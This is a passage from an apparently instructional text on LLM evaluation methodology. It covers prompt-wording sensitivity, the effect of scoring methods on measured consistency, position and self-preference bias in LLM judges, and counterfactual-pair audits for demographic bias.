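Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who will use a single prompt can compare models by their scores on their best prompts, while someone who wants a robust model should compare average scores across prompts. On one of their benchmarks, models based on LLaMA matched models based on T5 under the best prompts but scored lower on average.

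None of these measures shows whether individual answers change. Nalbandyan and colleagues therefore also computed the share of answer pairs that agree, as in the section on repeated runs, but across prompts. Mistral Large's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, varied by at most about 3 points, yet only 70% of answer pairs agreed. Some of the disagreement was probably between two different wrong answers, which doesn't affect accuracy.

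Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, offer two measures for classification, where a model has to put each item into one of $C$ classes. Let $p(c)$ be the share of wordings under which the model puts an item into class $c$. The sensitivity for that item is

$$S = -\frac{\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)}{\ln C}.$$

Sensitivity is entropy rescaled so that 0 means the same answer under every wording and 1 means an even spread over all classes. For items 2 and 4 of the refund table, the majority answer is the same under two wordings and different under the third, which gives a sensitivity of 0.92. Items 1 and 3 have a sensitivity of 0, so the average is 0.46. Calculating sensitivity doesn't require the right answers, so a company can apply it to real customer messages.

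The rescaling makes tasks with different numbers of classes hard to compare. An even split between two answers gives 1 with two classes but 0.26 with fourteen.

Errica and colleagues call their second measure consistency, but it compares different items that have the same right answer, so "class consistency" would be a clearer name. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares for two such items, it is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|.$$

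The correct answer to items 1 and 2 is yes. The model answers yes to item 1 under all three wordings and to item 2 under two, which gives a value of 0.67. For items 3 and 4, where the correct answer is no, the value is 0.33. A low value means that rewording causes different mistakes on different items, so a single correction to the prompt is unlikely to fix them all. Neither measure replaces accuracy, since a model that answers yes to everything gets perfect values on both.

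Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find a fault in a prompt. They asked Llama 3 to sort questions by the type of answer required, putting each question to it in 30 wordings. The ten most sensitive questions all concerned dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?". The test counts dates as numbers, but this rule wasn't in the prompt. After the researchers added a sentence explaining it, accuracy on these ten questions rose from 51% to 86%. Much of the model's apparently erratic behaviour came from its uncertainty about an unclear instruction.

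### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, published by Meta in October 2026, tested a much wider range of changes on newer models. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Their 15 kinds of change fall into four classes:

- Word-level noise consists of typing errors, missing small words such as "of", split or merged words, and extra spaces.
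- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrase rewords the question with other words, with another sentence structure, or freely. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

By default, the software adds noise by giving each word a 50% chance of a typing error, a far higher rate than most people's.

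Romanou and colleagues checked whether altered questions kept their meaning, concentrating on the four riskiest changes: typing errors, missing small words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found five that had lost crucial information, so 99.8% passed. In some of the failures, the software had damaged a phrase like "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

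This is good evidence that the questions still had the same right answers. It doesn't show that they were still as easy to read, and a person might also do worse on a page where half the words contain errors.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each class.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
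| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level noise hurt every model, and greater size helped only a little. Paraphrasing did almost no harm, except to GPT-5, and slightly improved the scores of two Llama models. Romanou and colleagues point out that a paraphrase by GPT-4o may be easier to understand than the original because its language is more standard. Human rewordings could therefore do more damage.

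The word-level class has six kinds of change and the others have three each, so picking the most harmful change in each class tends to give the word-level class a larger number. But the class would stand out anyway. For Claude Opus 4.5, typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces each caused a drop of more than 4 points, and no change from another class caused a drop of more than 2.

The averages are quite uncertain because they rest on only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for word-level noise runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's drop from paraphrase could be anywhere from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Oddly, GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5 points from nearly every change apart from padding, even from extra spaces around punctuation. Such a uniform loss may have a cause other than the rewording, such as a difference in how the researchers ran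 those tests.

Romanou and colleagues then ask how much of the variation comes from wording. They split the variance of the scores $Y$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

These are the between-item and within-item variances from the section on repeated runs, except that the answers to each item come from different prompt variants instead of repeats of one prompt. The brittleness score is the share $V_{\text{prompt}}/\text{Var}(Y)$.

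In the refund table, the model's majority answer is right under all three wordings for item 1, two for item 2, none for item 3 and two for item 4. The total variance is 0.243 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.111, so the brittleness score is 46%. *Brittlebench* reports scores of roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and more than 25% for the two commercial models.

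These figures are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each combination of item and variant only once. If an answer changes by chance, the calculation counts that as an effect of the prompt. If wording had no effect and the variances between and within items were 0.12 and 0.04, as in the earlier example, the brittleness score would still be about 25%. Chance probably played a smaller part for Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, but the study's single runs don't show how much smaller. Separating chance from the effect of wording requires repeated runs of every variant and the statistical models described in a later section.

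The researchers acknowledge that the score also depends on which changes they chose, since harsher noise would raise it for every model. Because the score is a share of the variance, it can also be high when the items differ little in difficulty. Romanou and colleagues give this as the reason wording accounts for more than half the variance on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which many models now do well.

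A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This includes cases in which only two neighbours swapped places, and some of the models were less than two points apart. Rank correlation better shows how much the order changed. One swap of neighbours among six models lowers it from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typing errors and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Padding therefore changed the order considerably, while most other changes had the effect of one to three such swaps. Rerunning the same prompts would probably have produced some swaps too.

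Word-level noise lowered scores most in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, it cut the success rate of Qwen 3 32B from 37% to 1%. The model copied the broken words into its programs, writing invalid lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The check that the noise preserved meaning covered only the multiple-choice tests, and it is debatable whether a programming task keeps its meaning when noise breaks up the names in it.

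Letting a model reason step by step helped only slightly. In a separate comparison using Claude Opus 4.5, three kinds of word-level noise lowered scores by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

### Why harmless changes have an effect

One explanation is that many test prompts are too vague. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt on seven datasets. A minimal prompt might give the model a film review without telling it to judge the sentiment or listing the labels to use. An instruction prompt states both the task and the permitted labels. The study tested ten variants of each kind on five small models, with and without instruction tuning.

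On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points on average across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across the instruction prompts. Mean accuracy was only about 3 points higher with the instruction prompts. On tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, some models did worse with clear instructions.

Vague prompts may give such unstable results because they make the labels very unlikely. After a minimal prompt, the labels often had probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, because the model assigned higher probabilities to other continuations. Researchers who pick the most probable label are then comparing numbers that are all close to zero, and a tiny change can reverse their order.

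Pecher and colleagues conclude that vague prompts cause a significant part of the sensitivity in earlier studies. The evidence for multiple-choice questions is strong. However, when the researchers couldn't find ten different instruction prompts, they had GPT-4o write the missing ones from existing examples. If the instruction prompts resembled each other more than the minimal ones did, the comparison overstates their benefit.

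Vagueness can't be the whole explanation either. The *Brittlebench* prompts specified exactly how to answer, and word-level noise still lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining sensitivity comes from the rules for scoring answers, as the title of *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025) suggests. The next section covers this dispute.

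Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for a cause inside the model. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be these lists for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the model gives to the right next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

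$$\log \pi(h_1) - \log \pi(h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient, a measure of how strongly the log probability reacts to small changes in each number. It follows that

$$|\log \pi(h_1) - \log \pi(h_0)| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert.$$

If a model represented two equivalent prompts by nearly the same numbers, the right-hand side would be small and the answers would have to be similar. An image classifier does something like this by moving pictures of the same kind of object closer together over many of its layers. Liu and Chu found the opposite in language models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

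The argument has weak points. The answers may differ far less than a high upper limit allows, and the straight-line approximation is least reliable when the distance is large. The comparison with image classifiers also isn't quite fair. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to a length of 1 before measuring distances, so those distances can't exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language models, because they report a distance of 70. Part of the growth may come from all the numbers getting larger in later layers.

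They also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This supports their account, though nearly identical internal states would probably lead to similar answers anyway.

Their comparison of different kinds of change is more useful in practice. Typing errors moved the internal representation furthest, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this order to the way a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the order fits the results in *Brittlebench*, where typing errors did more harm than paraphrases to much larger models.

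### Making models less sensitive

The easiest remedy is to write a clearer prompt with a few worked examples. In experiments by Pecher and colleagues, two examples per label gave the most consistent improvement, especially in instruction-tuned models. Calibration worked almost as well. The researcher gives the model a prompt with an empty input, measures its bias towards each label, and corrects its later probabilities for that bias. Unlike calibration, worked examples don't require access to the model's probabilities. Even with five examples in the prompt, however, Sclar and colleagues still found large differences between formats.

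Another remedy is to search for the best wording and use it for every item. In Sadrieh's tests of four models, a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for all items, which helps explain why this remedy often disappoints. The combination of wording and item accounted for 54% of the variability on individual items, and for more than 70% on some tasks. Asking in several wordings and combining the answers avoids the need to choose one, but it multiplies the number of requests.

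Sadrieh instead tries to train the sensitivity out of the model. The usual method is to include several wordings of each instruction in the training data. The training software calculates a gradient for each wording, meaning the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), and then averages these gradients. But the gradients often conflict. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings gave adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

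Sadrieh proposes resolving conflicts between the wordings' adjustments before averaging them. If three wordings would adjust a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is +1.3. Prompt-TIES, one of the two new methods, discards very small adjustments, finds the prevailing direction, and averages only the adjustments in that direction, which gives +2.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

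When all of a model's parameters were trained, the two methods nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual items, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings raised accuracy the most but didn't reliably reduce that variance. The two methods require retraining the model, so a company that rents access to a model has to rely on clear prompts or pay to run several wordings of each question.

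## How the scoring method affects measured consistency

Researchers have to score each reply before they can compare replies across prompt wordings. If the scoring method scores some correct replies incorrectly, even a model that always gives the same answer can look sensitive to wording.

### How scoring can go wrong

The simplest scoring method is text matching, in which a program searches the reply for the right answer. In the earlier example about a shop's return period, a program that looks for "14 days" marks "two weeks" as wrong, and a small change in the prompt may switch the model from one wording to the other.

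Log-likelihood scoring avoids written replies altogether. The software calculates how probable the model finds each answer option $a_i$ after the question $q$, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \log P(a_i \mid q)$$

This calculation uses the exact tokens of each option, so two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores (*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026). If the correct answer is 14 days and the model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.35, "30 days" 0.30 and "two weeks" 0.25, it passes a test that offers "14 days" or "30 days" but fails one that offers "two weeks" or "30 days". Many evaluations score only the option's letter instead, but then the letter has to appear exactly where the software looks for it.

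*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one model's accuracy on the same MMLU questions under four scoring set-ups. Three gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth put the question in a chat format and looked for the answer letter at the very start of the reply, where the model didn't reliably put it. That set-up gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Programs that read whole replies make other mistakes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scorer took the last option mentioned in the reply as the answer. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong, the scorer recorded one of the wrong options instead. This penalised only wordy replies, and on one test it gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points.

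Sometimes, though, a match fails because the model didn't follow the formatting instruction. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a test that required models to put the final answer in a box. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the scoring program failed to find an answer in 98% of Korean replies but only 13% of English ones. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, partly because following an instruction in Korean is itself an ability. A company whose software reads the box would also fail to get an answer from these replies.

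### The case against earlier studies

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from log-likelihood scoring and rigid text matching. They tested seven models on three multiple-choice and three free-answer benchmarks. Four models were open-weight, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which differed in features such as the instruction, option labels or requested answer format.

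The researchers scored the models by the conventional method where one was available, and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it label whether the reply matched the answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the model rankings from each pair of templates. The table shows the average correlations for the benchmarks on which both methods scored the same models.

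| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Four open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. The order on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, therefore hardly changed between templates when a judge did the scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, the order still changed a lot. The paper also reports a judge-scored correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure includes the three commercial models, which have no conventional scores. Adding clearly stronger models tends to raise a rank correlation because they stay at the top under every template.

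The scoring method could greatly affect a single model's measured consistency. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. With the worst template, its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring was 25%, no better than guessing. Some templates asked for a whole sentence such as "The answer is [choice]", so the letter probably wasn't in the position the software checked.

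MATH shows that a program can score answers as well as a judge if its rules are good enough. The MATH scorer simplifies mathematical expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and the models' ranking was equally stable whether the program or a judge scored the answers.

Messing found a similar problem in his own data. He tested MMLU with four prompt variants, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. A fifth variant lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. He left the variant out because it didn't ask for the same form of answer as the others.

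### What better scoring leaves unexplained

Hua and colleagues also had three students check Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were all correct or all incorrect. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which seems too strong for GPQA Diamond. On almost half of those questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others, even at temperature zero.

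The templates also didn't test word-level noise, such as typing errors, or padding, and both lowered every model's accuracy in *Brittlebench*.

Another limit of the study is that its judge had the easy task of comparing each reply with a known answer. Its verdicts agreed well with the students' (kappa 0.92 over all six benchmarks), and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results. Agreement was lower, at 0.67, on NarrativeQA, which has free-form questions about stories. In many evaluations, judges have even harder tasks with no right answer to compare against, such as choosing the better of two essays, and the judge's own inconsistency then becomes part of the measurement.

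### Swapping the order of two answers

Suppose the shop wants to know which of two models, X and Y, writes more helpful replies to customers. It can show an LLM judge a reply from each and ask which is better. The verdict may depend on which reply comes first, and the order-swap test measures how often it does:

1. Show the judge X's reply first and Y's second, and record the verdict.
2. Show the same two replies with Y's first, and record the verdict again.
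3. Check whether both verdicts favour the same model. If the judge picked the same position both times, it chose X once and Y once, and the pair counts as a flip.

Here are invented results for 100 customer questions:

| Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Interpretation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X is better | 40 |
| Y | Y | Y is better | 25 |
| X | Y | Judge picks the first reply | 25 |
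| Y | X | Judge picks the second reply | 10 |

The flip rate is 35%. X would have won 65 of the 100 comparisons if the shop had always put it first, but only 50 if the shop had always put Y first. The judge favors the first position, with a bias index of (25 − 10)/100, or 0.15. For comparison, a judge that tossed a fair coin would flip on half the pairs and favor neither position, while one that always picked the first reply would flip on all of them.

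*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to four judges, using summaries of 200 news articles. Each judge compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Which position the judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article.

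Other studies have found higher rates. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, 44% and 76% of 1,120 pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports flip rates of 56% for GPT-5.2 on one collection of long texts and 79% for GPT-4o-mini on another, where position decided most of the verdicts.

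The usual remedy is to have the judge compare the two texts in both orders and count a flip as a tie. This discards less information than it might seem to, because flips occur mostly when the texts are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports this pattern and also found that a judge's flip rate only weakly predicted how accurately it ranked texts overall.

Zarei and colleagues instead let the judge answer "equal" and had it assess the summaries criterion by criterion. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But a judge that called every pair equal would have no disagreement, so the share of pairs with a clear winner matters too.

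The order-swap test detects only the effect of position. A judge that always picks the longer text will pass it perfectly, because swapping the order doesn't change which text is longer. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first and 57% after the researchers made the models keep to a length limit.

### Repeating and rewording the judge's task

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same input. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbot conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3, the most consistent judge,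 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench cases.

Turning off random sampling removes most of this variation but doesn't improve the verdicts. On the summaries, accuracy against human labels was slightly lower without sampling than the average for single runs with sampling. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

To measure the effect of rewording a judge's instructions, a researcher has to separate it from run-to-run variation. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each item twice with instruction A and then twice with a reworded instruction B. They subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between A and B. The benchmark has 880 items, and they tested 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero.

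| Task | Possible verdicts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Judges from one company may share weaknesses, so the researchers treated each company's models as a group when they tested these results. With this grouping, only the first two losses were clearly larger than two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. The loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers merged the ratings into high and low. Most of the disagreements were also between neighbouring ratings, such as 3 and 4.

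The subtraction can hide the effect of wording if the judge is very erratic. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two instructions. The expected change in agreement is

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(p_k^2 + q_k^2\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

If a judge always answers yes under A and always no under B, the change in agreement is −1. If it answers yes with probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, the change is only −0.16, although its usual verdict still reverses. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded judge-task combinations in which answers to identical prompts agreed less than 90% of the time. They had no independent check that the paired instructions call for the same judgment, so some of the loss in agreement may come from small differences in meaning.

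Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, with five wordings of each judging instruction. Kappa across the wordings averaged 0.40 in their detailed results (the text also gives 0.24), compared with 0.89 across five identical runs. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. They report normalising the human figures to run from 0 to 1, so these may not be fully comparable with the judges' figures.

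The two studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. *JudgeSense* reports raw agreement between two short instructions, while *Prompt Lottery* corrects for chance agreement, compares five wordings and includes scales of up to ten points. The wordings in *Prompt Lottery* also vary more, for example in the role they give the judge.

Rewording the judge's instructions sometimes changed which model came out ahead. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under each of the five wordings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 1.00 for dialogue quality on one dataset but 0.18 for the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test. The low value is surprising because the judge had the right answers to SQuAD v2 and its scores for individual replies were comparatively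 consistent. The four models may have been so close on the 100 items in each sample that small changes in scores reordered them.

### Separating a judge's behaviour from the quality of the answers

If a judge gives mostly high ratings, the judge may be lenient or the answers may be good. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate these explanations with a model from educational testing. It assumes that each answer $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, and that the probability of a rating of at least $k$ under judging prompt $p$ is

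$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

The threshold $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of being rated $k$ or higher, so higher thresholds mean a stricter judge. The parameter $\alpha_p$ measures how sharply the ratings distinguish good answers from bad ones. The quality $\theta_j$ stays the same across versions of the prompt, while the other parameters can change.

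The researchers gave seven judges an original prompt and three versions of it, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. For each judge, they required at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality to reflect real differences between answers rather than estimation error. They also required the spread of quality among answers with the same rating to be similar under all four prompts, with a standard deviation across prompts of at most 10% of its mean.

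No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries but not for coherence. No judge met them on any image-rating task. The second requirement may also miss some problems. For example, a typing error that made a judge uniformly stricter would lower its ratings but could leave the spread within each rating about the same.

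Choi and colleagues recommend more detailed instructions, which made most judges more consistent in a follow-up test on dialogues. They also report a further improvement from asking the judge to reason step by step, but GPT-4o-mini became less consistent on all five criteria when asked to do this.

### Rotating judges

Repeating one judge's ratings can't remove that judge's bias. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models judge one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99. They propose rotating through several judges, so that the first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on until the cycle starts again.

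Suppose that, relative to the average of three judges, one scores a model's answers 1 point too high, one scores them correctly, and one scores them 1 point too low. If the lenient judge scores all 30 answers, the average score is 1 point too high, and scoring more answers won't reduce that error. If a judge is picked at random for each answer, the judges' biases still cause a typical error of $\sqrt{(2/3)/30}$, or 0.15 points. If each judge scores exactly ten answers, the biases cancel. Rotating judges this way still requires only one rating per answer, the same as using a single judge.

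Zhu and colleagues tested four ways of allocating five ratings per question on MT-Bench. They compared the ranking from each method with the ranking from the full panel, in which all five judges scored every answer.

| Method | Rank correlation with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.72 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.96 | 33% |
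| All five judges on one answer per question | 0.97 | 27% |
| Judges in rotation | 0.98 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges instead of one, and rotation adds a little more. The changes in first place are smaller than they look, because the full panel scored the top two models 8.75 and 8.72. Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, because the panel's average contains it too. Finding such a bias requires human ratings or answers of known quality.

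### What the dispute comes down to

Hua and colleagues are right that poor scoring can greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity. Some of the most alarming figures in older studies probably reflect the scoring software more than the models. Anyone who finds a large effect of wording should first read a sample of the replies marked wrong.

The remaining sensitivity depends on the task. It is small for easy questions in clean prose, and larger for questions near the limit of a model's ability and for prompts full of typing errors. The best scoring method also depends on the task. For mathematics, a carefully written program is as stable as a judge and easier to check. A judge works well for matching free text to a known answer, at least when the verdict is yes or no. When there is no right answer and the judge has to rate quality, its inconsistency can be as large as the effect under study, so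 a single judge with a single instruction isn't enough.

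## Changing one attribute of a person to detect bias

Counterfactual pairs, which differ only in an attribute that shouldn't matter, grew out of experiments in which economists tested employers for discrimination.

### From matched résumés to counterfactual pairs

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used birth certificates to find first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then surveyed people in public places about which race they associated with each name, and dropped names without a clear association. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly assigned a typically Black name to one résumé and a typically white name to the other.

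This design is a correspondence audit. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The names were assigned at random, so differences in résumé quality are very unlikely to explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan compared different résumés, relying on chance to even out the differences, because an employer might have noticed the same résumé under two names. A language model has no memory of earlier requests unless the software supplies one, so a researcher can run the correspondence audit with counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that are identical except for the name.

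Even when the texts are identical, a name can signal more than race. An employer who reads "Latoya" may also make assumptions about the applicant's social class. To check this, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up what share of the mothers of children with each name had finished high school. Within each group, names with better-educated mothers didn't get more callbacks. This is only weak evidence against social class as the explanation, because each group had just nine names.

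### Designing the test

Two audits of language models show the choices involved. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiscrimEval, a test created at Anthropic, and applied it to Claude 2.0, a model from that year. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 recent models in November 2026, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 24 configurations.

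The researcher starts with base cases, which are descriptions with blanks for the person's attributes. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model suggest 96 decisions that someone might delegate to a machine, such as granting a loan or a visa, and write a template for each. Young and Matthews used six cases of acute pain, which they drafted with Claude and edited, and 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset written by a clinical expert.

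Next come the attributes and the cue, the text that signals a group to the model. A cue can be an explicit label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or a name. Both audits used both. (The next section compares these cues with others, such as dialect.)

The researcher then fills each case with every combination of attributes, as she would run every prompt variant on every item. DiscrimEval has nine ages, three genders and five races, so each template produces 135 profiles. Using every combination separates the effect of race from that of age. It also lets her look for biases that affect only a particular combination, such as older women, although Tamkin and colleagues analysed each attribute separately.

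A given answer needs to be consistently good or bad for the person across templates. In DiscrimEval, the model answers yes or no, and yes is always the good outcome. If yes meant a loan in one template and a fraud investigation in another, bias against a group would lower the share of yes answers in the first and raise it in the second, and the two effects could cancel out.

The model must also be asked for a judgement that the case doesn't already state. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case and asked the model to rate the pain. Two of the four models copied the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of answers. A copied number can't reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing and grimacing.

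Finally, the researcher removes cases in which the attribute legitimately matters or the swap makes no sense. Tamkin and colleagues dropped templates about children, which would have produced phrases like "a 90-year-old child", and templates about decisions without a clear beneficiary, such as whether to issue a weather warning. They kept 70 of the 96 templates, which gave 9,450 prompts. Whether an attribute matters isn't always obvious. One of the six pain cases concerned sickle cell disease, which is associated with race in the United States, so Young and Matthews repeated their analysis without that case and reached the same conclusions.

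### What DiscrimEval found in Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues read the model's probability of yes, $p$, directly instead of counting answers. They converted it to log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The discrimination score is the average difference in log-odds between a group and the reference, a white man aged 60. A positive score means that the model favours the group. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98, so an equally strong influence on the model can look much smaller in the second case if the researcher compares plain probabilities.

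Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the reference, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when only a name signalled these attributes. To check that the results didn't depend on one wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite the cases in six other styles, including an emotional plea, a formal list and a sloppy message with typos. The size of the effects varied, but their direction was largely the same in every style.

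They also found that instructions could remove most of the effect. When the prompt told the model that using protected characteristics was illegal, or told it to imagine the profile without them, the average score fell to about 0.15. The new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the instructions hadn't simply made all the answers alike.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

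When the researcher has only yes-or-no answers, the usual tool is McNemar's test. Suppose she writes 1,000 loan applications, each in version A with a man's name and version B with a woman's name, and gets these invented results:

| | Approved in version B | Refused in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in version A | 560 | 38 |
| Refused in version A | 22 | 380 |

The model's decision changes in 38 + 22 = 60 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%. The man's approval rate is 59.8% and the woman's is 58.2%, a net gap of 1.6 percentage points.

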